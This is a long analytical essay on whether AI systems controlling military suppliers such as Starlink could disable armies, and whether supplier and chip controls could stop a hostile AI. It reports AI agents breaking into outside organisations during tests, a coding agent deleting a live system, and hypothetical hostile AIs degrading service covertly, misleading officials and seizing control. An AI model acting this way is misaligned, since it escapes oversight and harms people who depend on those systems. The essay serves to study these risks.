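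By April, callers to Starlink's phone line reached Grok first, and it could fix technical problems, open an account and place an order. They could also ask for a person to call back, which took about five minutes when PCMag tried it, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX интегрировала голосового чат-бота Grok в службу поддержки клиентов Starlink* (2026). In August the company said that Grok was handling more than 15,000 calls a day, diagnosing faulty hardware and shipping replacements, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026). *Представлен Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reported that by October Grok was handling about 20,000 calls a day and resolving about 70 per cent of them without human help, which would leave about 6,000 a day for people. The call volumes and the resolution rate come from the company, which sells the product.

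Grok therefore already works with customer accounts, and SpaceX can cut off a dish by disabling its account. But opening an account for a new customer requires much less authority than suspending an existing one. SpaceX has not said that Grok can suspend accounts or has any access to military accounts or speed limits.

The AI division, which was using the name SpaceXSI by September, has also described giving an agent more responsibility in the department that supports users of its AI products (SpaceXSI, 2026). The agent signed in to the same tools as the staff. At first it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve "every write action". The company called its approach "crawl, walk, run" and said that it would otherwise have needed perhaps 200 more employees. The agent can save that much labour only if people stop checking every step.

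A company that runs a military network would face similar pressure. Suppose an engineer has to approve 200 changes a day. At two minutes each, that takes six hours and forty minutes, leaving little time for anything else. The engineer will probably start to skim, and the company may then decide to check only a sample. After that, the agent would in practice be making the decisions, even if the company had never formally decided to let it.

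AI could also enter the management network by writing the code that runs it. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, joined SpaceX's AI division in August 2026. SpaceX had already called software development a "strategically important use case for AI" in its share filing. Its Starlink engineers may well use AI coding tools, but the company has not published how much of the network's code AI writes or who has to approve it. In October 2024, the chief executive of Google, which supplies cloud services to Israel's armed forces, said that AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it.

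An outage at Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and to Israel, shows what can happen without that approval. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one cloud service the previous December, after engineers let it make changes itself. The agent had decided to delete and rebuild the live system it was working on. The service helped customers track their spending, and no army is known to have been affected. Amazon called the incident small and blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, which had allowed the agent to change the system.

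### Breaking in

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers were human, and American officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports collected in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The attack is the best evidence of what an intruder can do from inside a satellite company's management network.

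Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attack unfolded. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, and as staff forced them offline, others took their place. Meanwhile, intruders had used a badly configured remote-access device to get into the management network. From there they sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network, most of them within 45 minutes.

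The modems accepted commands from the management network, so the intruders did not have to break into each one. They did not interfere with the satellite, and Viasat found no sign that they had tampered with the modems' software. A factory reset could restore a modem, but a replacement was quicker for many customers, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

The attack reached only one section of the network, which served mainly households and was run for Viasat by a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat. Viasat managed its government customers directly, and they kept their service even though they used the same satellite. Starshield's communications service also shares satellites with household Starlink, but it is unclear how separately it is managed. In the share filing, SpaceX calls Starshield a "secure, dedicated satellite network", but that does not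 describe the service Ukraine uses.

Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a "huge loss in communications". He later said that the army had used the satellite service mainly as a backup and that its land lines had kept working. The attack is therefore good evidence of how quickly an intruder can disable equipment, but much weaker evidence that disabling it cripples an army.

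### One faulty update

A single change can spread even further if a supplier sends it to all its customers at once. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike issued a faulty update for its software on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but the users included airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not reliably download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

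CrowdStrike's automated checker examined the update before release, but a bug in the checker let the faulty file through. The company also sent updates of this type to all customers at once, without trying them on a small group first. Afterwards it promised to release them in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived.

The CrowdStrike failure is only an analogy, because nobody attacked the company, no AI was responsible, and the company was not running weapons. But an intruder who controlled a military supplier's updates would use the same mechanism. Starlink's worldwide software failure in July 2025 is a closer example because Ukraine's army was using the network. A deliberate change to the same central software could presumably have spread as widely.

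### AI agents in other organisations' systems

AI agents have also carried out such a break-in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they had attacked mainly to find out how their test was scored.

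Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. That month the UK government's AI Security Institute published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, through software those targets relied on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web.

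These reports show that AI agents can enter an organisation's systems without anyone asking them to, but not that an agent has tried to seize a supplier's network and keep it. The real break-ins began in tests, which give agents tools and tasks that a company would not normally give a customer's chatbot. No agent is publicly known to have reached the management network of a company that runs military equipment. For such companies the incidents are only an analogy, though a close one, because the Viasat attackers also needed just one badly configured device to get started.

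The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An army that lost its satellite link in a similar attack might also have to wait a week to learn who had cut it, and many battles end sooner than that.

### Replacing people who might refuse

An executive could also bring in AI because employees might refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process them, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. The study describes three ways this might happen: leaders could openly build AI that obeys only them, somebody could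 give an AI a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

The argument is about overthrowing governments, but it also applies to a much smaller act by a supplier, such as secretly cutting off a customer's army. An engineer who thought the order wrong could refuse it, delay it, ask for it in writing or warn the government, while an AI trained to obey the chief executive would do none of these things.

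The Kherson order of 2022 tested that human check. SpaceX staff reportedly did as Musk asked, and the affected areas went dark on the company's internal coverage map, according to Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*. Although *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) reported that some employees were shocked, none is known to have refused.

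So the need for human cooperation did not protect Ukraine. The order came suddenly and probably took only a few people to carry out, and they may have known little about what was happening on the ground. An AI would have changed the result very little, but it might have changed what the public learned. Nearly three years later, Reuters found three people who knew about the order and were willing to describe it. If Musk had typed the instruction to an AI agent, he might have been the only human witness, and any investigator would have depended on logs that his company kept.

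Employees have had more success against decisions that take longer to carry out. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage. Some resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Google needed those employees for years of future work, so it took their objections seriously. Among cases involving military suppliers, this one best supports the Forethought argument, because a company that could do the same work with AI would have had less reason to listen.

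It is unclear how many people helped to impose the cap of October 2026. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* noted that nobody had explained how SpaceX carried out Musk's reported order. The White House informally investigated who was responsible, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times. There is no evidence that AI played any part in imposing the cap.

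SpaceX's directors would have trouble stopping such an order. Jacobs reports in *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO* that Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and holds 85.1 per cent of the votes. He can therefore choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

Replacing staff with AI also endangers the executive. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seized power with AI would make it easy for the AI to take power from them, because they would have to trust it and could not easily use humans to watch it. An executive who had removed the engineers would have the same problem. The comment concedes that if an AI seized power for somebody and then handed it over as instructed, this would be evidence of its obedience. Nobody can test either claim yet, but the first gives even a selfish executive a good reason to keep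 some independent staff.

### What still stands in the way

The table lists the main obstacles. Some are documented at particular suppliers, and others are common security practices that a given company may not follow.

| Route | Human approvals | Separate systems | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hands over the work | Engineers who review code and approve changes; Pentagon staff who test each new version of Claude | Customer-service tools that cannot reach network controls | Reviewers skim, or somebody gives an agent overly broad permissions |
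| AI breaks in | A second employee who must confirm any command to many devices | A separately managed government network, as at Viasat; updates released in stages | The intruder uses a real employee's access, or every customer depends on the same central software |
| Executives replace staff | Engineers who carry out the order; government officials who manage the contract | Logs held outside the company; foreign staff in the F-35 data laboratories | The executives abolish the approval, or officials learn of the change too late |

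A rule that two people must approve a large change is useful only if the AI cannot act as both of them. If approval means clicking a button on the management network, an intruder who controls that network may be able to give both approvals. A physical key that each person has to plug in is much harder to fake. SpaceX has not published how many people must approve a change to a military customer's service, or whether one of them has to be outside the company.

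Suppliers also differ in how many organisations an AI would have to get past. A false F-35 mission data file would have to get past the allied staff in the Florida laboratories and then pass each air force's own trials. A sabotaged version of Claude would have to get past the Pentagon's testers. A Starshield speed limit appears to need only a change to SpaceX's own settings, and in October 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected only after the drones had begun to crash.

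## What could a hostile AI do with a supplier's control?

A hostile AI is an AI system that pursues aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for it, using force if necessary. If one took over a major military supplier, it could probably disable or weaken the equipment of several armies at once. But it could not conquer anyone this way without weapons of its own or an army on its side.

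Nobody seems to have published the full argument for military suppliers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, comes close in passing. It argues that a large enough population of AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity. One of the methods it lists is infiltrating computer systems until the AIs can "disable or control most others' equipment". A supplier can already do part of this to its own customers, so an AI in charge of one would have a head start. Spelled out, the argument is:

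1. Many armed forces depend on a few suppliers.
2. Each supplier can act on all its equipment in the field from one place.
3. An AI that controls the supplier's systems can do whatever the supplier can.
4. The AI therefore does not have to defeat each force separately.

### Do the premises hold?

Many forces depend on the same few suppliers. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. The Navy was developing such boats partly for a possible war with China. An AI in control of Starlink at the time could have disrupted the American navy, the Ukrainian army and the Russian units that were using smuggled dishes.

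But America's opponents depend much less on American suppliers than the United States and its allies do. China has its own navigation satellites, and Russia's army fell back on radios and cables when it lost Starlink. An AI that controlled every American supplier would therefore weaken the United States and its allies much more than their opponents. It would need to control suppliers in several rival countries to disable every side's equipment.

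Suppliers have much more central control over services than over equipment that an army holds. In 2022, intruders in Viasat's network disabled tens of thousands of modems in about 45 minutes. Nobody could do the same to the world's F-35s by withholding mission data, and Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude on an isolated military network.

The third premise is true only until people intervene. An AI might have every password at a satellite company and still depend on ground stations and data centres that staff could unplug. How the AI got in also matters. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) studied five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine and argued that secret intruders who act faster tend to cause less damage and have less control over the result. Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignores several key factors. Even if Maschmeyer is right, an AI that the company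 had put in charge would presumably avoid most of this trade-off, since it would already know the system and have valid access.

So the AI could disable several forces without fighting each of them. Whether this would defeat them depends on what the AI could do to their equipment and what they could still do without that equipment.

### Four things the AI could do

The AI could deny service. TechRadar cites the correspondent Stefan Korshak, who reported from Ukrainian sources that mid-range drones had cut Russian road fuel deliveries by 60 per cent before the October 2026 speed cap. He said the cap then stopped the campaign "effectively at the flip of a switch". But pilots who spoke to Mint the following month, under the second cap, said slower drones could still hit Russian lorries, though more were lost on the way, so each target took more drones.

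Users quickly notice when a supplier denies them service. On 14 October, within a day of the first failures, Serhii Beskrestnov publicly stated the exact speed at which terminals were losing their connection, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*.

Quietly degrading a service could work for longer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal an AI out of control, describes a scenario in which a defence ministry lets a supplier's AI run its logistics. The system begins to reroute supplies according to its own view of the threats, and officials who question it accept its explanations. Six months later, a real disruption leaves forward positions short of supplies.

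That scenario is invented, but Ukrainian drone pilots have already had trouble recognising a deliberate limit. Several told Mint that the November restrictions sometimes seemed random. Their drones sometimes reached 125 mph over occupied territory but lost the connection at low speed on other occasions. A hostile AI could cause failures that looked like ordinary faults instead of imposing a fixed speed limit.

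Even random failures would eventually show up in an army's records. Suppose an army normally loses 40 per cent of its strike drones, and an AI secretly cuts the link to one in ten of those that would have survived. Losses rise to 46 per cent. By a common statistical test (a difference of two standard errors), an analyst would need about 270 flights to distinguish that rise from bad luck, which would take five to six days at 50 flights a day. The analyst might still blame better enemy air defences. An air force that flew only a few combat missions a week would need more than a year to collect the same evidence.

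The AI could also watch users without interfering with them. Ukrainian hackers needed a fake registration service to find Russian terminals in February 2026, but SpaceX could have learned each dish's rough location from the cell the dish reported to the network. An AI with that information could pass it to the other side's artillery. The users might never find out, because their equipment would keep working.

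Finally, the AI could alter what equipment does by changing its software. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden functions in AI systems, gives the example of a hostile state tampering with an autonomous drone so that it works normally in tests but fails to attack targets with an enemy's markings. The report ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest kinds of tampering, and some methods require access from inside the company, which an AI that wrote the supplier's updates would have.

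The table assumes the AI fully controls whoever runs the service, which for GPS is the US government. The entries are inferences from the cases, because no AI is known to have done any of this to an army.

| What the army uses | Deny | Degrade unnoticed | Observe users | Alter equipment | How quickly it bites | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite link (Starshield) | Yes, for one dish or all | Yes, perhaps for days | Yes, at least roughly | The dish, but not the drone carrying it | Seconds | Radio, cable, fibre-optic drones |
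| Fighter (F-35) | Only parts, data and updates | Yes, through poor mission data | Yes, through maintenance and flight data | In principle, through updates | Weeks to months | Jets that fly with ageing data |
| Navigation (GPS) | The encrypted signal for one ally, or the open signal for everybody | Hardly, since scientists monitor the signal | No | No, but false positions could misdirect weapons | Minutes for the broadcast, longer for keys | Other systems, inertial guidance, maps |
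| Commercial imagery | Yes | Yes, with late or doctored pictures | Yes, through each customer's orders | No | At once for new pictures | Saved pictures, the army's own drones, other sellers |
| AI model on the company's servers | Yes | Yes, with worse answers | Yes, if the company can read the prompts | Yes, by swapping the model | Minutes | Human analysts, older software |
| AI model on an isolated network | Only new versions | Only through a new version | No | Only through a new version | Months | The copy already installed |

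### Stopping a weapon is easier than firing it

With most of these controls, a hostile AI could stop or blind a force, but it could not aim or fire the force's weapons. The army issues the orders, and good encryption should keep the AI from forging them. To send a drone to a new target, the AI would have to change the program that carries out those orders.

Updates weaken this limit because they can change that program, and they weaken it more when the weapon makes more decisions by itself. The pilot of an F-35 with a sabotaged threat library would still decide whether to fire. But if a drone picks its own targets, an update could change what it treats as a target, which comes close to commanding the drone.

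*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a scenario from Forethought's work on coups. Once fully autonomous weapons are common, an attacker with advanced hacking skills might disable some of them and seize others at the same time. Armies still rely mostly on weapons that a person aims, but they are moving towards autonomy, partly to stop depending on their satellite suppliers. A drone with onboard guidance does not need Starshield, but it makes more decisions in software, which somebody has to write and update.

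An army can protect itself by testing each update on a few weapons and keeping the old version as a fallback. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that a customer without firm rights to stay on one version, or return to it, becomes dependent on the supplier. But tests may miss a hidden function, and a weapon that never gets updates falls behind the enemy's.

### Three suppliers and one AI

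A second and third supplier protect an army well only if all three are unlikely to fail together. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the army has a 10 per cent chance of losing any particular supplier in a given year.

If the army has one satellite network, its chance of losing the link is 10 per cent. If it has three networks and any one can carry its traffic, it loses the link only when all three fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. But suppose a strike requires a satellite link, fresh imagery and encrypted navigation signals, each from a different supplier. The chance of losing at least one, which would prevent the strike, is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 per cent.

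These calculations assume that the suppliers fail independently, so losing one does not make losing another more likely. An AI present in all three could break that assumption by disabling them all at once. Let s be the chance that it does so in a given year, and r the chance that any one supplier fails for its own reasons in a year when the AI does not act. To keep each supplier's total risk at 10 per cent, s + (1 − s)r must equal 0.1. The chance of losing all three substitutes is then s + (1 − s)r³, and the chance of losing at least one of three necessary suppliers is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)³.

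| Chance that one AI disables all three (s) | All three substitutes lost | At least one of three necessary suppliers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (fully independent) | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% (all the risk is shared) | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1 per cent shared risk makes losing every substitute more than ten times as likely. If all the risk is shared, the second and third suppliers add no protection. The strike that needs all three suppliers is then less likely to fail, because their failures fall in the same years, but in those years the army loses all three at once.

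Suppliers could end up sharing an AI without planning to, since many companies rent the same few models. The copies would still have to act together. The Cold Takes essay argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments would not help if the AIs had goals that conflicted with human ones and were willing to cooperate, which is a big assumption. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did work together, but they were all part of one company's test. An army choosing a backup network would still be wise to ask which AI helps run it, as well as who owns the satellites. Starlink and Starshield would not count as backups for each other, because they run on the same network.

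### How much would armies recover?

Armies can adapt, and Ukraine has quickly found alternatives to Starlink. It has used relay drones and mobile phone networks, and some units have used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that works even inside Russia. People familiar with the matter told Mint that some of the munitions used against the Crimean Bridge relied on HiSKY. But the service needs specialists to support each mission, so Ukraine is likely to reserve it for the most valuable targets. Many Ukrainian drones would have to go back to the manufacturer before they could use another network. If a hostile AI cut off service just before a major attack, the disruption might be enough for its purposes even if the army recovered a month later.

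Much of an army's equipment also works offline. Artillery still fires, and short-range drones still fly by radio. Without a connection, an army would mostly lose the ability to strike far away. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) credits SpaceX's links with letting Ukrainian drones hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. A drone following a stored route cannot easily hit a moving target. The links also matter for defence. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine retook 277 square kilometres north of Lyman, and that the October cap affected the drones now holding the new line.

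Another objection is that the AI would reveal its control by using it. Gartzke (2013) argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that showing an enemy what a cyberattack can do greatly reduces the attack's value, because the enemy can then fix the weakness. Maschmeyer writes in Lawfare that a victim can revoke the intruder's credentials, repair the software and remove any malicious code.

None of those fixes works well against a customer's own supplier, which issues the credentials and writes the software. Ukraine quickly identified the October cap but could not remove it. In November its military concluded that the new limits were "not random errors", in President Zelensky's words, quoted in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026). Knowing this did not end the limits, and Ukraine had no equal substitute, so the supplier's control still worked after it was exposed.

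A hostile AI would be in a weaker position than whoever ordered those caps. Once it revealed itself, the company's engineers and the government would probably try to take back control, so it might get to use the supplier's power only once. Blackmail would also be difficult, because a threat works only if the victim knows who is making it and believes it, and a believable threat would give the company time to lock the AI out. Gartzke points out that when a warning would spoil an attack, the attacker is tempted to strike without one.

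### A disabled army is not a conquered one

An army that has lost its satellite links still holds its territory. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to artillery barrages, which could clear a trench but still needed infantry to break through. Most of the damage from a cyberattack is temporary, so the attacker has to follow up with physical force before the victim repairs it.

*Applying Robert A. Pape's Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare* makes a similar point, drawing on the study of bombing. Pape, a political scientist, uses "denial" to mean coercing an enemy by attacking its military. He sets three conditions: the attacks must be effective in the disputed area, the pressure must last until the enemy gives in, and the attacker must be able to take the territory by force. An AI with SpaceX's controls could meet the first condition immediately. It could meet the second only if nobody regained control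 of the network, and the controls would not help it meet the third.

The Russian cut-off in February 2026 shows why the third condition matters, because Ukrainian soldiers still had to go in and take the ground. Antena 3's *Serviciile secrete SUA* relays a Bloomberg report that American military intelligence later estimated Ukraine had regained about 400 square kilometres, and linked the gains to Ukrainian drone strikes as well as the cut-off.

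A hostile AI might get around this by helping an army that was already attacking. It could cut the defenders' links at the right moment without the attackers knowing it existed. It might also recruit people through money, threats or promises, as the Cold Takes essay suggests, or build robots in factories it secretly controlled. A coup would need fewer soldiers than an invasion. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that past coups have succeeded with very few military resources when their timing was excellent.

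A hostile AI might gain influence over a government without fighting or disabling its army, if the government depended on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, describes governments coming to depend so heavily on advanced AI for critical operations that political power gradually shifts to whoever controls the AI. The study mainly considers companies and individuals, but it also names an AI system itself as a possible leader of a coup.

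These replies show that a supplier's controls could be very useful to an AI that had some other source of power, but less useful to one that had only the controls. Gartzke expected cyberattacks mainly to benefit states that already had strong armed forces, and the same is probably true of a supplier's controls. If an AI cut off one side in a war, the other side's army would take the territory, and the AI would have no power over the winner unless that army also depended on a supplier the AI controlled.

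## Could the same controls be used to stop a hostile AI?

In some cases they could. If a hostile AI seized drones, vehicles or radios that need a supplier's permission to work, people at the supplier could withdraw that permission, as SpaceX did to Russian troops in February 2026. Nobody is known to have tried this against an AI. It would work only if five conditions held:

1. People still control the supplier.
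2. The equipment stops working without the supplier's signal, key or update.
3. The supplier can tell the seized devices from friendly ones.
4. Somebody with the authority to order a cut-off does so in time.
5. The AI has not prepared a substitute.

If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice they would tend to fail together, because an AI skilled enough to take over an army's drones would also be more likely to have broken into the supplier and found another network.

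### Would the cut-off reach the right machines in time?

If an AI took over the management network, staff could still unplug ground stations and data centres, but that would cut off users everywhere, as Starlink's software failure did in July 2025. To disconnect only the seized devices, staff would first have to regain control of the management network and be sure they could trust it.

Cutting a link works best on a machine that someone steers remotely, like the Ukrainian drones that crashed in October 2026. A drone that follows a stored route and recognises its own target would carry on. If a copy of the AI ran on each drone, cutting the link would mostly stop people from seeing what the drones were doing.

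The February 2026 whitelist shows that a supplier can separate friendly dishes from hostile ones in the same area. But the whitelist relied on registration, and most Russian dishes had never been on the list. A hijacked Ukrainian drone would already be on it, with a genuine key. To identify the drone, SpaceX would need the army to report which machines had stopped obeying, or would have to look for suspicious behaviour itself.

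Cutting off terminals that behave suspiciously would also disconnect many friendly users. Suppose an AI has seized 1,000 of Ukraine's roughly 200,000 terminals, and a test identifies 95 per cent of the seized ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. SpaceX would cut off 950 seized terminals and 1,990 friendly ones. It could instead disconnect every terminal and reconnect each one when its crew confirmed in person that they controlled it. Ukraine's experience suggests that this would be slow, and that an AI with money could pay people to vouch for its terminals, as Russia did.

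Supplier controls can be too slow even when the supplier is willing to use them. After Ukraine's defence minister contacted SpaceX in January 2026, a speed cap took about five days and cutting off the unregistered terminals took ten. Hijacked drones could do their damage in an hour. The cap of October 2026 took effect overnight, but reportedly without the Pentagon's approval. Controls that fast would help against a hostile AI, but they would also leave an army exposed to one executive's impulsive decisions.

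Russia had no good substitute for Starlink ready in February 2026, which is probably why losing it hurt so much. A hostile AI could learn about the supplier's controls before it seized anything, and rent capacity on another network or choose equipment that doesn't need a network.

### Stopping the AI's own computers

A hostile AI also needs computers to run on. The most capable models use large numbers of specialised chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia, and the closest current debate about supplier control over AI is about these chips. Staff at a known data centre can cut the power, so a remote switch would help mainly where people could not reach the chips or did not know where they were.

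The American proposals respond to a different problem, the smuggling of chips into China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular way to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay shows the farthest away the chip could be. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its signal is at most 400 km away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by slowing the reply, but not nearer.

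The check fails if a smuggler copies the chip's secret key to another machine, which could then answer from the permitted country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could resist this kind of physical attack.

A location check cannot stop a chip from working, but the original bill, as published by the US Congress, also gave the Commerce Department a year to assess with the Pentagon whether chips needed additional mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that these might include a kill switch or a way to slow chips down, though the bill did not require either.

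Within months, in the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia and said that the American tracking proposal worried it, according to BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*. The Chinese internet regulator demanded documents about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed to have information from American security experts that somebody could locate the chip and disable it remotely, but it did not name them, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Claims from unnamed experts are weak evidence, but a Chinese buyer who wanted to rule out a hidden command would have the same trouble as an F-35 operator.

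### Is a kill switch itself a weakness?

Nvidia answered on 5 August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who took control of it could disable equipment everywhere. The company's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres.

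Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made users distrust the technology. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a lost phone, because the owner controls that feature.

Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, so it had a commercial reason to say all this. The argument is still sound, and it applies especially to a hostile AI. If people could stop every AI chip from one place, an AI that got into that place could stop the chips its opponents relied on and leave its own running. But Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch, because a buyer who knows about a control and who operates it can at least plan for it.

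Researchers who favour building controls into chips have proposed designs that do not need a secret command. One is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version that gives each chip a budget of calculations. The chip counts its calculations and slows down or stops when the budget runs out, unless a regulator has renewed it. A chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second would use up a budget of 10²¹ in about eleven and a half days. The study calls this a "pause button", because governments could halt large AI projects after the chips were in use.

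*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar control, in which a separate processor on the chip needs a steady supply of signed certificates from an outside party. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a more ambitious design that would check what the chip was doing and refuse forbidden work. The study notes that this would be useful because a forbidden calculation in a data centre, unlike enriched uranium, leaves no physical trace for inspectors to measure.

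A licensed chip stops when its renewal fails to arrive, so a hacker cannot shut it down just by discovering a secret code. This answers only part of Nvidia's objection. Anyone who took control of the office that renews licences could still stop the chips by withholding renewals, and an AI that stole the key used to sign renewals could keep renewing its own chips' licences for ever.

Supporters of these controls admit that nobody knows how to make them secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems as severe and unsolved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses adding licences to existing chips through software updates, but concludes that this is very unlikely to withstand a state that tried to break it. Cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help, but somebody has to install them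 on site, and people with that kind of access could usually cut the power too. Chip controls are therefore likely to be weakest in hidden or hostile data centres, where a remote switch would be most useful.

### The chip rules by late 2026

Congress moved towards tracking chips rather than disabling them. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that required neither location technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate's annual defence bill included the act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

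In early December congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the final defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She does not mention a requirement for remote shutdown.

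An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a "Catch-22" because companies were opposing the technology's use and then citing its lack of use as evidence against it. Nvidia weakened the objection on 30 November 2026, when it said that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where chips are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia had not said how it would punish customers who refused to run it.

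The location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from the research centre CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to find a building, so people trying to stop a hostile AI would get a rough list of places to search.

Converge Digest reported that Nvidia originally offered the tool as an optional, read-only service with no kill switch and no way to change how a chip behaves. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for one group of customers. This change does not turn the tool into a kill switch, but buyers cannot assume that an optional feature will stay optional. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, found no widely documented case in which Nvidia or its main rivals admitted to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

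### Independence removes the off switch

An army that makes itself independent of its supplier is safer if a hostile AI takes over the supplier. However, the supplier can then no longer stop the army's own weapons if the AI takes over those. For example, Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude on an isolated military network, which protects the army from Anthropic and from anyone who breaks into Anthropic. If the copy itself turned out to be hostile, only the army could stop it. Chip licences would let someone outside the army stop it too, but the army would again depend on a supplier for permission.

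For equipment with a human crew, I think the evidence so far favours independence from outside control. SpaceX's limits have repeatedly prevented Ukraine from using its equipment, while no AI is known to have taken over an army's weapons. A crew can also refuse to obey a hostile AI. The case for outside control is stronger for weapons that choose their own targets, because they have no crew to refuse, and an AI that seized one might seize thousands.

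Several arrangements might preserve some protection against wrongful cut-offs and some ability to make necessary ones. The first column of figures below is based on a 5 per cent chance that each body wrongly approves a cut-off, perhaps because an AI has deceived it. The second is based on a 5 per cent chance that each body fails to approve a necessary cut-off in time.

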